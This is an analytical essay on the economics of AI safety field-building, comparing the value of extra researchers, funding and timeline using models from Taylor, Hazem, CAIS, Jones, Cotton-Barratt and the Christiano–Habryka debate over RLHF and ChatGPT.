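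These cases are better evidence about theory and experiment than about serial time. A project can depend on theory and still employ thousands of people at once, as the atomic bomb project did. General relativity comes closest to the example Soares needs. By the account in the *PSA* discussion, Einstein stated its starting principle in 1907 and published the field equations eight years later, in 1915. That is more time than remains in the running example but much less than 25 years, and it may not have been the minimum. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, which suggests that a few people who think differently can sometimes shorten work that many who think alike can't.

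*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites broader figures from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers in the world rose about twentyfold, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. This could mean that headcount didn't matter, that ideas became harder to find, or that researchers often duplicated each other's work. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how far research can run in parallel. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping.

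### How long the minimum is

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord called this constraint serial depth. Builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first. Ord thought this was a reason to start some research early, but was less certain of it than of any other factor in the essay. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

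With five years left, whether the minimum is two years or 25 matters more than whether there is one at all. In the example with six paths, and one new path for every hundred recruits, a year is worth 120 recruits with no minimum, 200 with a two-year minimum and 600 with a four-year minimum. With a 25-year minimum, neither an extra year nor an extra recruit helps.

Suppose, again for illustration, that someone thinks these four cases equally likely, and that each year a path runs beyond the minimum removes the same amount of risk. Another year adds six such path-years in each of the first three cases, while a new path adds five, three and one. A year is then worth 18 ÷ 9 = 2 new paths, or 200 recruits, and the rate would be the same without the 25-year case. One of Soares's critics reached a similar conclusion, saying that if Soares is right we are probably doomed, so it makes sense to bet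 on the cases where he is wrong. But the 25-year case can be ignored only if the timeline is short. For someone who thinks transformative AI may be 26 years away, losing two years does the most damage in that case.

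## The value of one more researcher or dollar

The exchange rate depends on how much risk one researcher removes, unless the only benefit of an extra year is more research, in which case that amount cancels out. The amount also matters to anyone deciding whether to fund research at all. Several people have built spreadsheets to estimate it.

### Average and marginal value

Jordan Taylor's 2022 career spreadsheet gained extra rows after a commenter objected to its use of average value. For scenarios in which AI would be misaligned by default and safety work could plausibly matter, Taylor gave the alignment field a 10% chance of averting disaster, then divided that by the expected number of people in the field. With 500 people, each gets credit for 0.02%.

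Taylor used an average because newcomers don't know whether they will be among the few people who may do most of the important work. Taylor therefore gave each newcomer the expected contribution of a randomly chosen member of the field. One commenter disagreed, saying that a publication record or a place in a top PhD programme lets people guess. Averaging accounts for differences between people, but it doesn't answer the first commenter's objection that 500 people seem to have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have.

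In the added rows, each extra researcher contributes a small, constant percentage less than the one before. The user sets that percentage by guessing how much the field would achieve at half its size. The table shows the results of different guesses.

| Share of its effect that the field would keep at half the size | Value of one more researcher, compared with the average |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 100% |
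| 60% | 65% |
| 75% | 27% |
| 90% | 5% |

If half the field would achieve 75% as much, the 501st researcher removes about 0.0055% of the risk instead of 0.02%. Guessing 90% instead of 60% cuts the estimated value of an added researcher by a factor of about 12, and nobody has much evidence for choosing between the two.

### Risk reduction per doubling

The commenter suggested a different rule, in which each doubling of the total research ever done, adjusted for quality, removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. The suggested range was 5 to 10%. If x is the reduction per doubling and Q is total research in researcher-years, one more researcher-year removes this share of the remaining risk:

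−ln(1 − x) ÷ (Q × ln 2)

This is 0.074/Q for a 5% reduction per doubling and 0.152/Q for 10%. If 500 people do equal amounts of work and no work was done before them, each removes between 0.015% and 0.03% of the risk. Taylor's uncorrected 0.02% is within that range.

Correcting an average to a marginal value can therefore leave the answer almost unchanged, because the doubling rule also gives the field more credit in total. Ten doublings at 5% remove 40% of the risk, four times what Taylor allowed. The commenter anticipated this, noting that if disaster is likely with no research at all, there is more probability to divide among the levels of effort above zero. Counting work already done lowers the estimate. If past research equals everything the 500 will do, each person's effect halves.

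Another commenter doubted that anyone could specify how talent turns into safety. Someone might believe that no single researcher, however brilliant, will solve alignment, but that a whole organisation built around the right people could. The doubling rule can't represent this belief. A hundredfold increase in effort is fewer than seven doublings, so at 5% per doubling it removes about 29% of the risk, no matter who does the work or how they organise it.

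In the running example, the growing field does about 5,000 researcher-years of work in five years. If each doubling of total research removes 5% of the remaining risk, a recruit who works all five years removes 0.0074% of it, ignoring past research. If the remaining risk is 10%, the recruit lowers it by about 7 in a million. If each doubling removes 10% instead, the recruit's effect is about twice as large, but the exchange rate is still 311.

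### A calculator for one career

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) put the same rule into a calculator. He was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, choosing between working on AI safety and starting a company to give away the profits. To get a lower bound that would persuade sceptical friends, he tried to keep every assumption modest. He measured the result in donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives.

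The first input is a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe. Hazem attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%. Hazem no longer knew where 0.75% had come from, though he had used the AI model Claude to find sources. He now endorses the post only as a way to show what sceptical assumptions lead to. He also cites a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with strong track records put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%. The 0.75% figure lies between these forecasts, so it can still serve as a sceptical assumption.

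The second input, a 5% risk reduction per doubling, comes from the 2022 forum comment on Taylor's spreadsheet and was the calculator's default setting four years later. Hazem found no other framework and no measurement.

A student who graduates in May 2029 has about 3.6 years to work if artificial general intelligence arrives around the start of 2033. To estimate the student's own output, Hazem counts each of the first two years as 0.3 of an average researcher's year and later ones as 0.7, which gives 1.7 quality-adjusted years. The 0.3 comes from Kyvik's 1989 study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output. Those researchers were tenured academics, so applying the figure to new graduates in AI safety is a guess.

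He compares the 1.7 years with a field total of roughly 15,000 person-years. That matches the work 1,100 people would do between April 2026 and the start of 2033 if their number grew by 21% a year. The total therefore seems to include the 500 or so people in policy and advocacy and to omit past research. Counting only the 600 technical staff would reduce it to about 8,200 and nearly double the student's share.

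Hazem then multiplies by 30%, which he calls a judgement call, because someone else might have done the job almost as well. His only evidence is that applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows 1.25-fold. This could mean that good researchers are scarce and therefore hard to replace, but it could equally mean that there are too few jobs and mentors for the able people who apply.

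Hazem estimates that about 90 billion lives are at stake. He assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives an expected 165 billion future people. He halves that to account for the chance that civilisation recovers from an AI catastrophe, and adds the 8 billion people alive today. He also assumes that GiveWell's charities can save a life for $4,000.

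The calculation from these inputs runs as follows.

| Step | Result |
|---|---:|
| Addition to the field's work (1.7 ÷ 15,000) | 0.0113% |
| Share of the risk removed, at 5% per doubling | 0.00084% |
| Absolute reduction, with a 0.75% risk | 6.3 in 100 million |
| After the 30% counterfactual share | 1.9 in 100 million |
| Expected lives saved, with 90 billion at stake | 1,700 |
| Equivalent donations, at $4,000 per life | $6.8 million |

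Hazem's own total is $13.6 million, twice as much. He may have used different inputs. In a comment posted on the day of publication, he gave the reduction per doubling as 7%, and combining that with $5,400 per life instead of $4,000 gives $13 million. The $5,400 is his adjustment for the chance that AI arrives soon and makes the donation pointless, by ending poverty or by killing everyone. But he also applies that adjustment later, when he converts the $13.6 million into an $18.4 million mid-career donation. If so, he counts it twice.

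Alternatively, the calculator may leave out the 50% chance of recovery, which would raise the number of people at stake to 173 billion and the result to $13.1 million. One of Hazem's tests supports the first explanation. Lowering the catastrophe risk to 0.38% cuts his threshold from $5.1 million a year to about $2.5 million, and lowering the reduction per doubling to 3% brings it to $1 million. If the second change is made on top of the first, the threshold should be $1.1 million if the reduction per doubling started at 7%, but $1.5 million if it started at 5%.

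A factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties. Replacing 0.75% with Samotsvety's actual figure of 25% multiplies the answer by 33. Hazem also assumes that safety research has no chance of doing harm, which one commenter called the biggest omission.

Readers can also mistake the figure's purpose. McAleese, whose headcount the running example uses, at first took the figure as a reason to do safety research instead of funding it. Another commenter pointed out that the comparison is with donations to GiveWell's charities, not donations to AI safety. A donor who wants more alignment research needs to know how much research a dollar buys.

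### What a million dollars buys

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building non-profit, commissioned models of the value of an added researcher or dollar. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains their unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community, at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them).

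Other work counts for more or less. CAIS values an hour of a professor's time at ten times a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student at a tenth. It also weights topics, from zero for those it thinks have little to do with safety to 100 or more for those it thinks matter most. The expected QARYs from one participant in a programme are

scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

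where the integral runs over 60 years and hours are a fraction of a full working year. The benefit of a programme is the difference between the total with it and the total without it.

CAIS first considers a simple case in which a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years and then work for 58 years. The programme shifts their research from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness. Each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the group adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

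The models then add more realistic assumptions one group at a time. CAIS applied the models to four programmes: the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day residential course with scholarships for high school students; MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates that CAIS has since replaced; a well-funded student group at a top university; and stipends for undergraduates doing safety research. The table gives QARYs per million dollars after each step.

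| Assumptions included | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chances of reaching each kind of job | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance of topics | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The last step cuts the results by factors of 20 to 70, mainly because CAIS discounts research by 20% for each year it is delayed. CAIS reasons that new research topics often grow exponentially, so people who join early have more influence on their direction. At that rate, a year of research eight years from now is worth a sixth of a year of research today.

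Under the CAIS discount, later work is worth less but still counts, whereas the running example has a deadline, and work done after year five counts for nothing. The deadline removes about half of the discounted value of work by someone who starts full-time research in two years and continues. For someone who would spend the next eight years finishing a degree and a doctorate, it removes everything except their work as a student, which CAIS values at a tenth of a scientist's work. The programmes for younger students therefore look much worse on a five-year timeline than in the table. The student group, which includes people already doing PhDs, would lose least.

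CAIS describes most of the assumptions behind these results as first-pass guesses, which its staff and outside practitioners made quickly and then adjusted to be consistent with each other. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to check the assumptions about it. The results depend most on the weights for relevance, and switching between two plausible views of which topics are worthwhile can change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold.

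CAIS also applied the method to events for working researchers, and estimated that a $5,200 social event at a large machine learning conference produced 29,000 QARYs per million dollars. That estimate depends on a very slight expected shift in what many attendees study afterwards. It is also an average from one cheap event, and a funder with a million dollars couldn't run 190 more of them with the same effect.

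### The baselines

As a benchmark, CAIS compared these numbers with the results of paying people to do research directly. In one baseline, $500,000 funds a scientist for a year and yields 84 QARYs, or 170 per million dollars. In the other, funding a PhD student for five years takes $250,000 and yields 8.7 QARYs, or 35 per million. A reader asked how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 QARYs.

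The estimates depend mostly on the choice of person and topic. CAIS assumed a scientist ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so a year of the scientist's work is worth 100 QARYs before adjustments. The time discount over the year and a productivity slightly below its peak reduce this to 84. The student's work gets the same factor of 100, which is halved for inexperience and then cut by 90% for being a student. Five years of this work, discounted by about half, come to 12.5 QARYs. The reply to the reader called this calculation very rough and gave a corrected figure of 8.4, close to the 8.7 in the results.

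Another reader found that every ability setting in the published code was one and asked where the tenfold ability came from. The answer affects which programmes look worth funding, because they are compared with the baseline. If the scientist had average ability, the first baseline would fall to about 17 QARYs per million dollars. MLSS, which looked like a poor use of money at 19, would then do slightly better than paying a scientist.

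### Thirty thousand dollars per researcher

There is a simpler estimate for AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together to work on research projects. An assessment of the programme put the cost at about $30,000 per new researcher. To compare this with the CAIS models, the assessor assumed that each new researcher does ten quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) of work, which gives 333 QARYs per million dollars.

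A reply explained that this figure was too high under CAIS's rules. At a 20% annual discount, even an endless career starting today is worth about five years of present research, and a ten-year career is worth about 4.5. CAIS also counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. The assessor then assumed that half of the recruits become scientists, ignored the rest, and arrived at about 75. A three-year delay before people start would halve that. If the count also stops after five years because transformative AI arrives, about 15 remain.

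Even the corrected figure isn't comparable with those in the CAIS table. Including ability and relevance multiplied the results for CAIS's programmes by about 4 to 9, but the AI Safety Camp calculation includes neither. It assumes that every project is exactly as relevant as adversarial robustness.

The $30,000 covers finding and training a researcher but not employing one. If a year of timeline is worth 311 researchers, offsetting a lost day takes about 0.85 of a researcher. Recruiting that many at AI Safety Camp's price costs $26,000. If the same funder also pays them $500,000 a year for five years, which is CAIS's figure for a highly talented scientist, the total is about $2.2 million. The lower price is right only if employers have money for salaries that would otherwise go unspent or do no good. If they would have hired someone else, the recruit adds little at either price.

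### How much a society should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts with what people will pay to avoid dying. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual income per head. This figure includes no value for future generations, who make up most of the 90 billion in Hazem's calculator.

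In Jones's model, a society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk. If s is the share it spends on reducing risk, the best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. The risk is 1%, and the value of a life is 180 times a person's yearly consumption. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8%, so the society should spend nearly that share of its income.

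Jones's fuller model gives much higher numbers. In the main case, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would eliminate a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of income every year. When Jones repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, the best share averaged above 8%. Spending little or nothing was best mainly when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

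Under the rule of 5% per doubling, a 1% increase in total effort removes 0.074% of the risk, about seven times Jones's minimum. With 1% of risk remaining, his formula gives 0.074 × 1% × 180 = 13.3%, which means a society should spend nearly 12% of its income. But even 1% of US income is about $290 billion a year, enough to employ 580,000 researchers at $500,000 each. The commenter who proposed the rule meant it to hold over some range of effort, and a field hundreds of times its present size may well be outside that range.

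Jones has no better evidence on effectiveness than the forum writers do. In his random draws, spending a year's income eliminates anywhere from 0 to 99% of the removable risk. His result shows that spending can be worthwhile under many assumptions about effectiveness, but it doesn't estimate what the next million dollars would do.

### Which inputs rest on measurement

Some numbers in these models, such as McAleese's headcount, come from observation. Programmes' budgets and participant numbers are also known. Studies of academics show how unevenly research output is distributed, at least when measured by publications.

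The reduction in risk per doubling has no such basis. Nobody can observe it, because the catastrophe either happens once or not at all. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* mainly complains that nobody knows how effective the work is, though it doesn't say the work is bad. It suggests that people early in their careers hedge across different views of what matters, for instance by taking a well-paid job and donating.

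Replaceability is just as poorly known. A training programme could learn something about it by tracking how many narrowly rejected applicants became alignment researchers anyway, or by asking employers whom they would have hired instead of its graduates. Hazem found no measurements of replaceability and doubted that anyone could make them.

Replaceability is the more serious gap for the exchange rate because it lowers the value of a recruit but not that of an extra year, which goes to people already in the field. Inexperience has the same effect. By Hazem's weights, a new graduate who works for all five years of the running example does 2.8 years of average work. If the counterfactual share is 30%, only 0.84 of those years are additional. With the field growing to 1,556 people, it then takes about 1,850 such recruits to match one extra year, instead of 311. If the share is 90%, it takes about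 620.

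## Recruits who bring in further recruits

The calculations so far count only a recruit's own research. Some recruits also teach courses, supervise newcomers, start organisations or persuade friends to join. When these effects are included, a recruit adds more than five years of work over a five-year timeline, so fewer recruits can make up for a lost year.

### The field-growth multiplier

Suppose the field grows only because its members bring in others, and a new recruit is as good at this as anyone else. The recruit then becomes the first of a group that grows as fast as the field. At 21% a year, the group has on average 1.21 members after one year and 2.59 after five. Over T years it does

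(e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g

researcher-years of work, where g is the growth rate in continuous form (0.19 for growth of 21% a year). With five years left, that is about 8.4 researcher-years instead of 5. The ratio between the two, about 1.7, is the field-growth multiplier.

An extra year at the end of the running example is still worth 1,556 researcher-years, but each recruit's group now contributes 8.36 researcher-years instead of 5. This lowers the exchange rate from about 311 added researchers per year of timeline to about 186. Making up for the loss of the whole fifth year takes 236 recruits, because their groups have only four years to grow.

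The table gives the rate for other timelines and includes a case where half of the growth comes from members' recruiting and half from outside events. The figures are illustrative and assume no crowding.

| Years left | Recruits bring in nobody | Members cause half of the growth | Members cause all of the growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 439 | 399 | 361 |
| 5 | 311 | 243 | 186 |
| 10 | 404 | 241 | 134 |
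| 20 | 1,358 | 452 | 117 |

With 20 years left, the recruit's group does about 232 researcher-years of work instead of 20, a multiplier of 11.6. That again assumes a field of 27,000 people.

Even with full compounding, one recruit can offset only a limited amount of lost time. A field of 600 that grows by 21% a year gains a member about every three days, so someone who joins today puts it three days ahead of schedule. That recruit can make up for at most about three lost days, however long the timeline is, and about two if five years are left.

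Crowding still matters. At λ = 0.5 the exchange rate is 302 with the multiplier and 486 without it. The growth rate matters less than before, because faster growth now makes both the last year and the recruit more valuable. In a 2024 talk, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the field's growth at 28% a year. At that pace the exchange rate would be 412 if recruits bring in nobody and 209 with the full multiplier.

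### Whether early work counts for more

Toby Ord's 2014 essay, which the discussion of serial time drew on, is about when to do different kinds of work on existential risk. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, summarises its advice as mostly favouring growth and course-setting first, and the research itself later. Early growth has more time to compound, and people working close to a risk's arrival have a better idea of what research it requires.

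Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also gave reasons to do some of the research early. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives late, many people will have had a chance to work on its safety, but if it arrives soon, only those already working on it can help. If research has diminishing returns, an extra unit of work is worth more when AI arrives soon, because less work will have been done in total.

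He built two models to compare work that assumes AI within 20 years with work that assumes it 20 to 70 years away. In both, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, so an extra unit is worth 1/x, where x is all the work anyone will do before the deadline. One model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. The value of work on early AI, relative to work on late AI, is then the product of three ratios:

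- how likely early AI is compared with late AI;
- how relevant today's work is to early AI compared with late AI;
- how much total work late AI will receive compared with early AI.

Small groups of researchers at the institute supplied estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The medians multiply to 3.3, so by these estimates, work on early AI is about three times as valuable.

In the other model, work attracts more work. If someone raises the total done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher than it would otherwise have been. Under logarithmic returns, that increase is worth the same whether the deadline is near or far, so only the probabilities and the amounts of past work matter. With median estimates of 0.22 and 3 for these, work on late AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models and warned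 that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion. Individual estimates for the total work each case would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30.

The model in which work attracts work gives the same multiplier as the formula above. A researcher-year done today grows into 2.59 researcher-years by the end of the running example, and one done in year four grows much less. The recruit's five years again add up to 8.4. Whether a recruit is worth 5 researcher-years or 8.4 therefore depends on which of Cotton-Barratt's two assumptions is more accurate.

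Early researchers achieve more because they get the easiest problems, but they leave harder ones for everyone who comes after them. If the field does 3,000 researcher-years of work in total, it gets equally far whoever solves the easy problems. Cotton-Barratt's 1/x already accounts for this, since x includes all the work still to come. So solving the easy problems makes an early recruit more valuable only if it causes more people to join or lets others start work that had to wait.

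### Do members cause the growth?

Better AI systems, news coverage and money also bring people into the field. If these factors alone determine how many people join, recruits bring in only people who would have joined anyway, so the multiplier is 1 and the exchange rate stays at 311.

80,000 Hours credits some of the field's growth to the surge of interest that followed advanced language models, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruiting. It also expects that a sale of shares in Anthropic could bring a wave of donations, which would pay for more jobs. That growth would depend little on whether one more researcher had joined this year.

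The best survey evidence for recruiting comes from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team funded. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%.

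Those figures probably overstate the multiplier. The funder was evaluating its own grants, partly by asking people it considered promising. An influence in someone's top four may also have made no difference, if that person would have found another way into the field. One person can name several programmes, so adding up the recruits credited to each would count some people more than once.

The career histories accompanying the survey show how hard it is to separate the causes. One researcher, Adam, had assumed that superintelligence wouldn't come in his lifetime. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group, made most of his close friends there, and grew more convinced as language models kept improving. At one of the group's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, where he now works. He might never have joined without the group, or stayed if the models hadn't improved.

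The effect of outside events on recruitment is easier to see among older recruits. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. Five interviewees said public debate about AI risk was reaching people far beyond the existing community, just as cuts in government, charities and large technology companies left experienced workers looking for new jobs. Most of the professionals came forward in response to an earlier article on the same subject, so they aren't a random sample.

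Governments have also created jobs directly. The largest technical employer in the headcount behind the running example is Britain's AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023 and has about 50 technical staff. Earlier recruiting helped to supply people for these posts. Kidd said in his 2024 talk that several MATS alumni worked at the institute, including its head of autonomous systems.

Application numbers are more useful. The growth rates Hazem cited, 1.8-fold a year for MATS applications and 1.25-fold for working researchers, also appear in Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). If each researcher attracted a fixed number of applicants, applications and researchers would grow at the same rate. Instead, applications per researcher are rising by 44% a year, enough to triple in three years. Some of the rise may come from MATS becoming better known, or from AI making applications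 quicker to write. Even so, most of the growth in interest doesn't seem to come from having more researchers.

Comparing monthly applications with the dates of major model releases would be a better test. Recruiting by members should produce fairly smooth growth, while outside events should produce jumps. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Even a jump wouldn't be conclusive, because a new model may prompt people to look for a course that exists only because earlier members created it. Comparing similar universities with and without a student group would come closer to showing what recruiting adds.

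### Mentors and jobs

The multiplier also depends on there being jobs for the extra people. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run AI safety research fellowships, estimated that about 2,000 people would complete such fellowships in 2026. A technical field of about 770 people growing at 21% a year adds only about 160 people in a year. Some fellows will replace people who leave, and the headcount may be too low, but there are clearly many more trained candidates than new posts.

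Kidd said in a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes a round with 2,203 applications, in which mentors ranked 189 applicants as people they might take. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list. If one of the 126 had never applied, someone on the waiting list could probably have taken the place. A researcher who persuades one more good candidate to apply therefore adds only the difference between that candidate and the person who would otherwise have got in.

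In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what limited hiring. Many technical organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had money. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality suffers, so employers look for candidates who need little help. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also calls research management a substantial bottleneck and notes that good research managers needn't be great researchers.

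MATS, at least, has plenty of willing mentors. Mentor applications are growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than fellow applications. The programme accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but planned to accept 27% for winter 2026. MATS reports that a typical cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The shortage is more likely to be of mentors who meet its standard, or of long-term jobs where a senior colleague has time to supervise.

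Caution in hiring may also be part of the problem. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports 670 applications for one post, while others stay empty for months. Some employers said they would rather leave a post unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

If supervision is what limits growth, the multiplier depends on whom a programme recruits. A junior researcher needs a mentor's time before providing any, whereas an experienced manager can create room for others almost at once. One view in *Survey of AI safety* is that recruiting should concentrate on experienced people, who can run organisations and bring colleagues with them. Most recruits don't take up organisational or recruiting work. Most participants in Kairos's fellowship for people who build university groups, for example, have gone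 on to research roles.

The wait before a junior can supervise anyone matters a great deal when the timeline is short. Kidd says that researchers take a long time to produce and that many drop out along the way. Suppose every recruit needs three years before they can bring in others. To keep the field growing at 21%, each person past that stage has to bring in about one newcomer every three years. Someone who joins today then adds about 5.7 researcher-years in five years, including the work of the people they bring in. The multiplier drops from 1.7 to 1.1, and the exchange rate rises from 186 to 274.

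### Quality and departures

Fast growth might also lower the average recruit's ability or understanding of the problem. Under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all improved over successive MATS rounds. One commenter thought the median participant had become steadily worse, and that half of the participants could barely explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who attended the fourth and eighth rounds guessed that quality had fallen slightly, though the fourth had included more very weak participants.

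They may all be right, because they are judging different things. Technical skill could rise while familiarity with AI risk falls. Another commenter suggested that the early rounds drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and that most of them had already applied.

A general decline in quality doesn't raise the exchange rate, however. Suppose everyone who joins after today's recruit is worth half as much as a present researcher. The recruit's group then does the equivalent of 6.7 years of work instead of 8.4. But later arrivals make up most of the field in its last year, so that year loses a larger share of its value, and the rate falls from 186 to 161. The rate rises only if the people a recruit brings in are worse than others who join at the same time. A commenter who had helped with recruiting workshops from 2018 to 2020 called such efforts "low-information, high-leverage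 bets", since the recruiter knows little about what people will do afterwards, including whether they will go into capabilities work.

How much departures matter depends on what causes the field's growth. The 21% growth figure is net of departures. If members' recruiting produces all of that growth and new recruits leave as often as everyone else, the multiplier already accounts for departures. If outside events produce all of it, nothing offsets a recruit's departure. In that case, if a tenth of recruits leave each year, the average recruit does 3.9 years of work in a five-year timeline, and a year of timeline is worth about 400 recruits.

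## Converting people, papers and money into days of acceleration

To use an exchange rate, a programme needs to know how many days of timeline it costs. Nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can observe the world in which the programme never ran. The usual method is to multiply three guesses:

days of acceleration = share of AI progress caused × length of the period in days × part that nobody else would have done

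Suppose a team produces 1% of all AI progress over two years, and others would have done half of that work in the same period. Without the team, the field would have made 0.5% less progress in those two years and needed another 3.7 days to catch up.

Paul Christiano guessed how much his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI. He worked on early language models and on RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its output. He thought he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He put his effect at a few tenths of a percent of progress, which perhaps took a few days off the timeline, since 0.3% of three years is about 3.3 days. His estimate already excludes work that others would have done without him, so discounting it for that work again would be double-counting.

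At the running example's rate of 311 added researchers per year of timeline, about three more alignment researchers make up for 3.3 days of acceleration. Christiano would probably ask for fewer, since he thinks losing a week in 2018 did little harm.

The method treats a day of progress as a fixed quantity. If AI research runs five times as fast by the end of the timeline, the field could make up 3.3 days of 2018 progress in about 16 hours. The estimate is then too high, unless the early work helped speed up the later research.

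### ChatGPT and the ten billion dollars

Christiano published his guess in a footnote to a defence of his RLHF work. He added the footnote long after arguing with Oliver Habryka in the comments. In the defence, he argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was worth money to them. He also expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of total progress, because they are few and aren't trying to speed it up.

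Habryka found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. In his view, ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Anthropic was the only other company that had built its own RLHF system, and many of its people had come from OpenAI.

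Christiano thought other differences mattered more. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, its underlying model had improved since GPT-3, and the public hadn't noticed how good such models already were. People would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, so he thought it more reasonable to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, than to count $10 billion as new money. He was also sure that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have made something equally good without the earlier RLHF work. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have dropped RLHF if Christiano had argued that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI.

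Habryka then compared the $10 billion with total investment in AI, which he put at $200 to $500 billion in 2023, including spending inside large companies. He guessed that this total varies by about 50% between years, and that half of the variation depends on which products succeed. That half would be $50 to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to account for 8 to 20% of it to reach $10 billion.

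Christiano had been thinking of a much smaller total. Relative to Habryka's total, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5%, a figure Christiano was happy to accept. He guessed that this increase would bring powerful AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. If progress rose in proportion to spending, a 2 to 5% increase for one year would bring powerful AI 7 to 18 days closer, so he was assuming that extra money buys less than proportional progress. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

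Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT went more directly towards general AI than most AI investment does, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies. He considered his estimate quite a bit higher than Christiano's but not enormously far from it, although the argument had begun over whether RLHF mattered much at all.

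### How much depends on single events

One of Christiano's objections was that if every cause of investment in AI got about as much credit as Habryka proposed for ChatGPT, together they would explain far more variation than there is. The other causes include OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and how well the transformer (the design behind modern language models) turned out to work.

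He later corrected this in Habryka's favour. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, and variance is the square of the typical deviation. If investment typically deviates by $100 billion, then 100 independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². So there could be a hundred events as important as Habryka thought ChatGPT was, but not a thousand.

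Christiano and Habryka disagree mainly about how much AI progress depends on single events. Christiano tends to attribute progress to underlying conditions, such as model capabilities and the price of computing, and expects someone to exploit them before long. Habryka thinks more depends on who does what and when. Without ChatGPT, the investment would have come some months later on Christiano's view, and powerful AI would have been delayed by much less, whereas on Habryka's view some of the investment might never have come.

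Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, after analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any consumer application before it. But its popularity doesn't show how much later a similar product would have appeared without it.

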